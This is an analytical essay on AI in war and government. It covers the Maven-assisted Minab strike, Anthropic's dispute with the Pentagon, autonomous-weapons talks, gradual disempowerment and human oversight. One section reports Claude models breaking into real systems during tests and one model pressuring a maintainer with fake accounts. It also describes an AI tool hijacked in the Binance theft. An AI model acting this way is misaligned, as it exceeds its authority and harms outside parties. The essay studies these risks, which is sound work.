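Maven is software from the American company Palantir that helps the US military find and choose targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that it helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That averages at least one target every 86 seconds, so twenty teams sharing the work would have had at most 29 minutes per target. But planners may have chosen many of the targets before the war, so these averages can't show how long anyone spent on a particular one.

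On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article that retells a Bloomberg investigation.

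The newsletter's headline overstates the findings it describes. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI was one cause, alongside flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts. Newsweek adds that people ignored warnings. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, The Next Web reported that month. He also said he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The US military also says that people make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military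 confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision in this case.

The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing its findings, as members of Congress demanded in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). It had not done so by 26 November, so the public doesn't know why Maven recommended the site, what the officer who approved the strike saw, or whether anyone looked for a newer picture. An analyst working from the same old records might have made the same mistake without AI.

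The speed argument is weak here, whatever the Pentagon finds. A building doesn't move, and nobody has suggested that this one was about to launch anything. Commanders may want to hit many targets at once to preserve surprise, but they could check each building beforehand. A person's final approval also means little if that person had only Maven's recommendation to go on.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

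The day before the strike, President Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude. The dispute was about what the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, could do with the model. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

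Amodei objected to using Claude for autonomous warfare because he thought it was not yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He objected to its use for surveillance because, he argued, AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. Better models would weaken the objection about reliability but strengthen the one about surveillance.

The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called the concerns "understandable" in February but said the department had many other vendors, who would never hold a veto over it. He threatened either to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Those threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

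The department then made the designation. In August 2026 the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, though the department was free to choose another vendor. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a different law, holding that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's job. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it.

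The best argument for the department is that elected governments, not companies, should decide how to fight. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to a vendor reserving control over lawful military uses of technology that a mission depends on. A commander can't plan an operation around a tool that might become unavailable partway through. This is a reason to buy from another vendor, which Anthropic had offered to help with, but it doesn't oblige a company to sell its model for every purpose.

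Anthropic's "veto" was also weaker than a real veto, because the restrictions were only a term in a contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the restrictions, so the department had the real authority over the model's use. This lessens the concern about vendor control, but it also makes the contract a weak safeguard against autonomous killing.

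During the appeal, two judges suggested that AI's unpredictability helped justify the department's caution, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. One called the model a "fundamental black box". Yet the government had conceded in the district court that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. If unpredictability justifies caution, it does so equally for models from vendors who agree to all lawful uses, and it supports Anthropic's refusal to let Claude fight on its own.

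### The UN talks

Many governments want a treaty because a limit that depends on one company disappears when a competitor accepts the contract. In November 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states banned blinding lasers, met in Geneva to review it but failed to agree to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. Decisions under the convention require consensus, and JURIST reports that the US and Russia were among those opposed. The US preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons.

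A group of government experts will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one, but under the consensus rule a few opponents can block it.

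Russia's position has some basis, since existing law already forbids attacks on civilians. But that law also requires judgements, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and it was written with human commanders in mind. In *ICRC president*, a speech to the UN Security Council three days after the conference, Spoljaric (2026) urged that no weapon or method of war put hostilities beyond human control. An instrument could make that demand more specific by limiting what types of target an autonomous weapon may attack, and where and for how long it may operate. It would still need separate rules for systems that only make recommendations.

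### Access as a weakness

Delegating decisions to AI can damage security even when no weapons are involved. An AI agent needs permissions to do its work, such as access to a company's files or payment system, and it may use them in ways the company never intended. A model's mistakes also become riskier when it acts with little supervision, as the district court noted in Anthropic's case.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they did, but concluded that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings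 were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

Testers had asked these models to attack, so the cases are poor evidence of how often an ordinary office assistant would break into anything. They do show that telling a model the limits of its authority does not replace a barrier it can't cross. A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute supports this. In July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often, although it often described attacking as harmful when asked separately.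 The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and newer Claude models attacked less.

An AI agent that follows instructions can also be dangerous if they come from the wrong person. Computer scientists call a program a "confused deputy" when someone without authority tricks it into using its own authority for them. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

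The AI tool used in the Binance hack was the company's own. The security executive Ori Segal argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the tool was the only new element, and that the other steps needed no AI. The thieves might have done as well by exploiting a careless employee with the same access. But a company usually thinks hard before giving one employee access to everything, and may be less careful with a tool that everyone finds convenient. Tomašev and colleagues' rule of granting an agent only the permissions its task requires would limit the damage whether thieves exploited an employee or an AI tool. Before granting any permission, a company could ask what a thief could do with it in an hour, and require a second person's approval for anything whose loss would be too damaging.

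## Democracy and collective self-government

A company can decide how much authority to give an AI agent because the files and money are its own, but a government's powers come from its citizens. A prime minister who hands some of those powers to an AI system therefore acts on behalf of millions of people, including those who voted for someone else. Whether this delegation is legitimate, meaning that citizens have good reason to accept it as rightful, depends on what gives anyone the right to govern.

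### Authors of the rules they live under

Personal autonomy concerns one person's life, while collective autonomy, or self-government, concerns the rules that bind a whole community. It requires the people who live under those rules to also make them. Rousseau wrote in *The Social Contract* (1762) that obeying a law one has prescribed to oneself is freedom.

Almost everyone loses some votes, so being an author of a law can't require getting one's way. On the usual view, a woman who voted against a road tax is still one of its authors if her vote counted as much as anyone's, she had a chance to persuade the others, and she can campaign to repeal it. Wolff disagreed. He thought only a unanimous direct democracy preserves each citizen's autonomy, a standard no modern state could meet.

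A good result doesn't by itself make a decision legitimate. If a foreign government secretly rewrote a country's tax code and improved it, the citizens might decide to keep the new code but could fairly object that nobody had asked them.

Philosophers disagree about why it matters who makes the rules. On the instrumental view, democracy is valuable because it tends to produce good government. Elections remove bad rulers, and open debate exposes mistakes. This view implies that people should prefer another method if it reliably did better. On the procedural view, democracy is fair in itself, because it gives people who disagree an equal say. David Estlund combines the two views in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He counts good results in democracy's favour, but denies that knowing better gives anyone the right to rule.

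An instrumentalist would have to accept government by AI if its record were good enough, much as Raz accepts an authority that serves people better than their own judgement would. A proceduralist would ask whether the citizens had authorised the AI and could dismiss it.

### Asimov's Machines

In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four computers called the Machines run the world economy, and people have never been so peaceful or prosperous. Then the Machines seem to make some costly mistakes. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, learns that the Machines made them on purpose, to ruin the plans of a few powerful people who wanted to undermine the Machines. They have concluded that humanity is safest if it can't make certain decisions. Sorota stresses in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* that the people the Machines ruined will never learn why, or how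 to seek redress.

An instrumentalist who cares about correcting mistakes has good reason to refuse the Machines, even though they do little harm and bring enormous benefits. Readers know the Machines are right because Asimov wrote the story that way, but people living under them would have no such assurance. The Machines hide their reasons and sideline the people most likely to look for faults. A democracy can vote out a foolish leader after four years, but nobody could remove the Machines if they went wrong.

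For a proceduralist, the Machines would lack legitimacy even if they never made a mistake. People accepted them as managers of the economy but never agreed to let them decide who may oppose them. In the story, the robot psychologist Susan Calvin replies that humanity never controlled its future anyway, because economic and social forces it didn't understand always shaped it. She is partly right, since nobody voted for the Great Depression. But people could still pass banking laws to prevent another depression, whereas the Machines act to stop people from opposing them.

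The main problem with the Machines in the story is that nobody can control them. Most of the procedural objections would disappear if they published their reasons, if a parliament could overrule them by an ordinary vote, and if their mandate expired every four years unless voters renewed it. They would then resemble a central bank.

### Voters already delegate

Citizens elect representatives to make laws, and those representatives leave interest rates to central bankers and drug approvals to regulators. Sorota calls this a "paradigm of deference" and thinks it has prepared people to let AI decide as well. This delegation also poses a problem for anyone who considers government by AI illegitimate, because it is unclear why voters may hand decisions to representatives they don't know but not to software.

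| | Elected representative | Appointed official | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election | Voters choose her | Elected politicians choose him | A ministry usually buys or builds it |
| Removal | Voters can reject her at the next election | Politicians or courts can dismiss him under set rules | A ministry can switch it off if someone else can still do the work |
| Reasons | She has to defend her votes in public | He often has to give reasons that a court can review | It can produce reasons, which may not be the actual grounds |
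| Subjection to the law | She pays the taxes she votes for and can go to prison | He does too | It pays no taxes and no court can punish it |

A legislature could address the first three rows by approving each system in a public vote, keeping enough staff to replace it, and requiring a minister to defend its decisions. The fourth row is harder to change. Representatives may have to live with the results of their decisions. One who votes to start a war may have a son of military age, and one who cuts the bus service may have a mother who relies on it. This check is imperfect, because a rich politician can close a public hospital and use a private one. An AI system has no such stake in its decisions, but it also can't use them to enrich itself, as a politician could by voting for a tax break they would receive.

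The objection therefore shows that AI may do much of an official's work under a politician who is accountable for it, but not that AI could replace the politician.

Sorota also makes an argument based on recognition, an idea Francis Fukuyama revived from Hegel. On this view, people want others to acknowledge them as free and equal, and democracy satisfies this wish better than its rivals. An algorithm can neither respect nor disrespect anyone, and even if it explains its decisions perfectly, Sorota writes, "a decision explained is still a decision imposed." But that is equally true of every law a citizen voted against. Sorota's argument about recourse is more persuasive, because a citizen who can't find anyone with the power to change a decision has no reason to keep arguing.

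### The space between people

Braun warns that delegating decisions to a machine can do political damage even when the machine decides well. This warning draws on Arendt, who held that action takes place between people without things as intermediaries, and that politics depends on plurality, the fact that many different people share the world. The public realm is the space between them, where they argue, persuade and make promises. Braun concludes that every decision people hand to a machine makes this space smaller.

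Suppose a town has to close one of its two libraries, and fifty residents come to a meeting about it. A pensioner explains that no bus would take her to the other library, and a man who came to complain about taxes offers to organise lifts. If the town instead used software to compare visitor numbers, it might close the same library and save everyone an evening, but the residents wouldn't have to justify themselves to one another, and they would still be strangers when the next dispute came.

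Braun goes too far in claiming that every decision handed to a machine diminishes public life. Citizens don't meet to discuss a pension calculation when a clerk does it, so nothing public is lost when a machine does it instead. Arendt separated politics from administration, and automating the pensions office could even enlarge the public realm if it gave people more time for public meetings. The loss that worries Braun occurs when a machine makes a decision that people who disagree would otherwise have settled together. A busy government may be especially keen to automate such decisions because they take a long time and involve a lot of argument.

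### Helping citizens find common ground

AI can also help people make decisions together. Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine" takes its name from Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who tied the legitimacy of laws to free discussion among equals. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues tested it on small groups of people in Britain. It worked as follows:

1. Each member of the group wrote an opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
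2. A language model drafted several statements for the whole group.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system chose the one with the broadest predicted support.
4. The members criticised that statement, and the system revised it.

Participants preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, a modest lead, and their views moved closer together. The human mediators were participants assigned to the role, not professionals. Group members never spoke to each other during the process. They wrote to the AI and it wrote back to all of them, which is a limited form of the deliberation Habermas or Arendt had in mind.

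Sorota describes two uses of AI in real politics. Taiwan's vTaiwan platform analyses thousands of comments on a proposal and shows where people agree and disagree, but makes no recommendations. It contributed to rules on ride-sharing. In Deschutes County, Oregon, organisers of a civic assembly on youth homelessness used AI to record and summarise discussions that would normally be private. Outsiders can see highlights if the members consent. The Gradient's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Demos* describes a less encouraging pilot in Finland, where the innovation fund Sitra had software phone residents and analyse their answers. Automation made it easier to consult many people, but the pilot struggled to reach a varied group, and the language processing had flaws.

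Critics object to the assumptions about democracy behind some of these tools. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* observes that research on using AI to improve or replace the institutions that aggregate opinions often leaves such assumptions unstated. *AI Has a Democracy Problem* argues that people form their preferences in the course of governing, so a government can't simply collect and count them. This objection is weak against vTaiwan, which shows people each other's opinions before anyone decides, but stronger against a telephone survey.

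Whoever summarises a debate has some power over it. If 3,000 people comment on a water bill and the summary leaves out what the 40 farmers among them said, a councillor who reads only the summary won't find out. The organisers could publish the original comments too, and let participants reject a summary that misrepresents them.

### Proxies that vote

César Hidalgo has proposed giving each citizen an AI proxy, a software agent that learns their views and votes on every bill in their place, which would make representatives unnecessary. With Jairo Gudiño and Umberto Grandi, he tested how well language models could predict people's policy choices in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024). Brazilians chose between policies from the programmes of the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election, and the models predicted choices they had not been shown.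 They did better than a rule that assumed people always side with the candidate closest to their own politics. This is encouraging, but the rule was easy to beat because plenty of people disagree with their own party about something.

Even fairly accurate AI proxies could change the result of a vote. Suppose 52% of citizens favour a bill and the proxies cast 80% of votes correctly. If they misread both sides equally often, the bill gets 51.2% (0.8 × 52 + 0.2 × 48) and passes. If they misread 25% of its supporters but only 15% of its opponents, it gets 46.2% (0.75 × 52 + 0.15 × 48) and fails, although their overall accuracy is still about 80%. Proxies that all ran on one model could easily share this kind of bias.

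Wolff thought that a citizen who sends a proxy with voting instructions keeps her autonomy. But she can't give instructions about a bill she has never heard of, so an AI proxy would have to guess her vote from what she thought before the debate began. She might have changed her mind if she had heard a nurse describe the ward that the bill would close. AI proxies could also debate each other and might agree on a good compromise overnight, but citizens on the losing side would then face a law without having heard the case for it or had a chance to answer.

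A proxy that only showed its user how it would vote, and why, would avoid much of this. She could correct it on the bills she cared about, though she would probably approve whatever it suggested on the others, as many voters already do with their party's advice.

### A minister called Diella

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement and promised that it would rid government contracts of corruption. Diella had launched earlier that year as an assistant on the state's website for public services. Albanians could not vote it out, and a parliamentary committee could hardly hold it to account. But the appointment decree made Rama responsible for creating and running Diella, so a human kept the formal authority.

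Even if Diella awarded the contracts, whoever wrote its rules for scoring bids could favour a friend's company. A state agency developed Diella, and in December 2025 the Albanian authorities placed the agency's head under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. The suspicions don't prove that, but they show why a minister that can't take bribes offers little protection against corruption by the people who run it.

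Hasanaliaj (2026), in *Albania’s AI Turn*, asks who is in charge when algorithms shape a government's decisions. Rama still promotes Diella. In September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that Albania had created it to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

Some voters might welcome an AI with real power. In 2021 IE University in Madrid asked people in 11 countries whether they would reduce the number of members of parliament and give the seats to an algorithm. About 51% of Europeans and 75% of Chinese respondents were in favour, but 69% of British respondents were against. The question combined two proposals, so someone who only wanted fewer politicians could have said yes. Most respondents had never used a modern chatbot, and their views may have changed since. A low opinion of politicians is also weak evidence of trust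 in AI, because people who dislike their representatives may mainly want better ones.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Diella's appointment was at least a public act that people could mock or oppose. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how citizens could lose control of their government without anyone announcing it. Their argument runs:

1. States, economies and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
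2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems need human work and thought.
3. AI that does the work better or more cheaply removes this need.
4. Governments and companies then have less reason to serve people, and people's deliberate choices carry less weight.
5. A loss of influence in one area causes losses in others, for example when a company that needs few workers spends its profits on lobbying for weaker labour laws.
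6. People could therefore lose the ability to shape their own future, although no AI ever seized power.

A state depends on its citizens for taxes, for soldiers and police, and for the officials who write and apply its laws. This dependence gives citizens some leverage. Soldiers, for example, can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the policing and paperwork, a government could ignore a general strike. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their people. Many of these states give their citizens little say in government. Norway is an exception, probably because it was already an established democracy when it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when the dependence that helped create them weakens.

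Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even what they need to live.

Elections could continue while people hand decisions to AI systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people may keep formal authority after losing effective influence, and counts disempowerment as permanent only if they also have no realistic way to regain that influence. For example, a parliament might vote to shut down the software that runs the power grid, then learn that no engineer in the country can run the grid without it.

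*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) explains how governments might get into this position. Once software can allocate money in seconds, a committee that takes six weeks seems too slow to keep. Without the committee, people get less practice at making decisions, and so are less able to challenge the software later. This is plausible but not inevitable, since many countries still use juries even though a single judge would be faster.

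The process could also begin while most people still have jobs. Sharma and colleagues expect workers to compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If these teams win because they are efficient, but their work reflects the AI's values more than their human members', important decisions could drift away from what people want even while people are still involved in making them.

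### Objections and replies

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that AI is more likely to leave a small group with nearly all the power than to take power from everyone. It points out that humans would still own the companies, land and machines after wages disappeared, and if AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to these owners. The few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control, provided developers had learned to make AI do what people intend. The essay's rough guess is that such a concentration of power, or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals, is about ten times as likely as everyone losing power to well-behaved AI.

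Defenders of the original argument reply that owning things doesn't guarantee control. English aristocrats owned most of the land before the Industrial Revolution, yet much of the new wealth went to other people, and kings became figureheads. These examples give either side only partial support, because the power that kings lost went to other humans. The dispute also matters less to an ordinary citizen than it seems, because she has no more say if fifty owners make every important decision than if machines do.

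The same essay argues that handing decisions to AI that shares people's aims could be a great improvement, and that refusing might be a serious mistake. An instrumentalist can agree. A proceduralist can agree too if citizens choose the arrangement and can end it, but not if a few officials choose it for them.

The essay also suggests that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. That is true of some slow problems, but people respond by voting, striking and refusing to cooperate, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that these methods stop working. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* argues that readers often accept that people will matter less to the economy but avoid the implications for the state and culture. This criticism doesn't apply to *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, which considers all three in turn.

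In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects to the argument's assumption that people are passive. People have often organised against new technology, from the Luddites who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. Jedlička also expects the EU, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely.

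This usefully corrects any account in which nobody fights back. But the writers had leverage because the studios needed scripts, and if the argument is right, AI will remove that kind of leverage. The Luddites had much less, and Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, while employers and governments still need the people who resist.

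*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions the first step, which may overstate how well institutions serve people today. If institutions already serve people badly, citizens have less influence to lose, but they may also be worse at noticing the loss and at acting together to stop it. The objection therefore weakens the description of the present more than the warning.

### What experts expect by 2030

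*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, including the loss of human agency. The experts estimated the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, meaning more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democratic norms. They answered in three rounds in late 2025 and could revise their estimates after seeing one another's reasoning (the Delphi method).

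Even if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions, the experts' average estimate of this chance was above 5% for all 24 risks and above 10% for five of them. Loss of human agency wasn't one of the five, so its estimate was between 5% and 10%. Concentration of power in a few hands was one of the five, at 11% with precautions and 18% without. This ranking fits the objection that a small group is more likely to take power than humanity as a whole is to lose it.

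The percentages are rough. Experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than others do, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than people with good forecasting records do. But they also acknowledge that their scale may suit attacks and accidents better than slow social change. Five years is also a short time for a process that Kulveit and colleagues expect to be gradual, so an expert could, without contradiction, give it a low chance by 2030 and a much higher one by 2050.

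## What makes human oversight effective

Keeping a person in charge is the most common answer to worries about losing control to AI, but having a "human in the loop" doesn't guarantee that the person can do much there. Baum, Kiener and colleagues note in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) that most major frameworks for governing AI treat human oversight as indispensable. Yet the nurse who had ninety seconds for each dose was formally in charge, and so were the Dutch officials who examined parents' claims without knowing why a model had selected them.

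### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons made "meaningful human control" a common demand, because a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little. Governments adopted the phrase before anyone had defined it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions, both of which a system must meet.

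The first condition is tracking, which means the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, so that it would act differently if those reasons, or the facts relevant to them, were different. Robodebt failed this test. Suppose one woman truthfully reports no income until she finds a job. Another earns the same over the year but hides her wages while claiming for the same fortnights. Averaging their yearly income would have given both women the same debt unless they produced payslips.

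The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be able to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and to recognize that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but responsibility traces back to their decision to drink. If somebody drugged the driver's tea, it traces to that person instead. Robodebt arguably met this condition, since government lawyers had warned about averaging before the scheme began. That made it easier to say who should answer for the false debts, but it didn't prevent any of those debts.

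Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. A ship's automatic defences can be under meaningful human control if the officer who switches them on understands them and they fire only at targets she would want them to hit. A clerk who approves every letter may have no such control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also stress that a system can meet both conditions and still serve bad ends, for example by tracking the wishes of a corrupt minister.

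They leave open whose reasons the system should track. A benefits system might track those of the minister, the legislature or the caseworker, and whether it is under control could depend on which is chosen. A further difficulty, raised by Kozlovski (2025) in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, is that reasons often don't support a single answer. If a school committee has equally good grounds for two rules on travel grants, a system that picks either rule fits the committee's reasons, even though the committee hasn't chosen between them.

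Robbins thinks this approach skips a step. *What machines shouldn't do* (2025) argues that people must settle which decisions a machine should make before asking how to control it. Robbins argues that machines should not make evaluative decisions, because nobody can measure how well they make them, they lack the necessary moral agency, and they might change people's values. People also judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, which he says current AI can't provide. *Meaningful Human Control over Opaque Machines* (Robbins, 2020) distinguishes evaluative decisions from descriptive ones, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. Some evaluative decisions mix description with judgement, such as whether a job applicant is "reliable", and others are pure judgement, such as who ought to get the job.

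Robbins is right about the order of the questions. A reviewer can check a reported fracture against a second scan, but has nothing comparable to check "reliable" against, so adding a reviewer helps least with the decisions where people most want one. A complete ban goes too far, though, because it would stop a student from asking a chatbot whether an essay is any good, and because people sometimes evaluate inconsistently themselves, as the American asylum judges did. A ban is a good default for evaluations that seriously affect somebody else.

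### When review adds errors

Even for decisions with a right answer, a reviewer can add more errors than they remove. Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 cases and gets 950 right. A reviewer checks them all, corrects 30% of the system's errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its right answers. That removes 15 of the 50 errors but adds 19 new ones, leaving 54. If the system gets only 800 right, the same reviewer removes 60 errors and adds 16, reducing the total from 200 to 156.

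| Right answers from the AI | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Right answers overridden | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 200 | 60 | 16 | 156 |
| 900 | 100 | 30 | 18 | 88 |
| 950 | 50 | 15 | 19 | 54 |
| 990 | 10 | 3 | 20 | 27 |

Review reduces errors only when the reviewer corrects more answers than they spoil. This happens when *c·e > w(1 − e)*, where *e* is the share of cases the AI gets wrong, *c* is the share of those errors the reviewer corrects, and *w* is the share of right answers the reviewer spoils. For this reviewer, the AI has to be wrong in more than 6.25% of cases. If a hospital buys more accurate software and keeps the same review procedure, review can therefore switch from reducing errors to adding them, even if everyone works as before.

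The reviewer can check a selection of cases instead of all of them. Suppose the system flags the 100 cases in which its confidence is lowest, and these include 30 of its 50 errors. A reviewer who sees only those 100 corrects 9 errors and spoils one or two right answers, which leaves about 42 errors. That is fewer than if she reviewed all 1,000 cases, and she has ten times as long for each one. The plan depends on the system's errors being concentrated among its low-confidence cases, and it leaves the 20 high-confidence errors uncorrected.

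A simple count of errors also treats them all as equally harmful. If each missed overdose does ten times as much harm as a wrongly overridden dose, reviewing every case from the 95% accurate system reduces the total harm from 500 units to 369, even though it increases the number of errors.

Review may also have purposes that the count doesn't measure. A reviewer can explain a decision to the person affected, notice that a rule doesn't suit a case, refuse an unlawful order, or stop a system that starts behaving strangely. A clerk who only checked whether Robodebt had divided by 26 correctly would have found almost no errors. These purposes need different arrangements. A reviewer who explains refusals needs time to talk to people, and one who may have to refuse unlawful orders needs protection from dismissal.

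### What experiments find

The 30% in the example is an assumption, but people often miss a machine's errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong. In a 2023 experiment in the journal *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

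Warning people that an AI makes mistakes doesn't reliably help them catch those mistakes. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) cites a study in which people who couldn't program often missed critical flaws in an AI's data analysis, even though the researchers had warned them.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites evidence that people also make the opposite mistake of discounting an AI's advice when it is right, as when bail judges overrode an algorithm and did worse. The same reviewer can make both mistakes, so telling her to trust the system less, or to trust it more, corrects one but makes the other more likely.

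In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. They used Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of the individual results; researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both where people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). The table shows the same pattern, with the same review improving a weak system's results and worsening a strong one's.

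These experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they involved much weaker AI than people use now. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the average loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. It adds that human-AI combinations showed losses in making decisions but gains in creating content, where a person can take a draft and improve it.

A newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), finds a larger loss. AI agents update it as studies appear, finding and reading the papers and extracting the results under a protocol the researchers registered in advance. It puts human-AI combinations 0.53 ahead of people alone, but 0.35 behind whichever of people or AI does better alone. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experiments also test the AI by itself. A hospital deciding whether to add AI to its doctors needs the first comparison, while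 one deciding whether to add doctors to its AI needs the second.

A person and an AI system working together can still do better than either would without the other. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants made stock decisions with help from a language model that used the output of a standard optimisation method. Averaged over three versions of the task, they scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, the language model using the method without people and people using the method without the language model. People who have information the system lacks, or who make different mistakes from it, can add much more than a reviewer who sees only the system's own summary.

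### Supervising an agent

Most of those experiments concern single answers. An agent that carries out forty steps to book a conference leaves its user with much more to check. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents weakens the skills it requires. Because an agent keeps asking for permission and its requests are nearly always harmless, the user stops reading them, which developers call approval fatigue. She also practises the task less and loses track of what the agent is doing, so she is poorly prepared to step in when something goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

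Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the developer will end up training agents to write smooth summaries of plans that nobody has examined.

They suggest that this loop could occur but don't demonstrate it. Their evidence that overseers get worse comes largely from users' own accounts and from research on other kinds of automation. Loss of attention is better supported than lasting loss of skill, on which the colonoscopy studies have conflicting results. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks her to authorise steps in a plan already under way. Experienced users of coding agents do adapt, but partly by giving the agent more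 freedom, which is safe only if they notice its failures.

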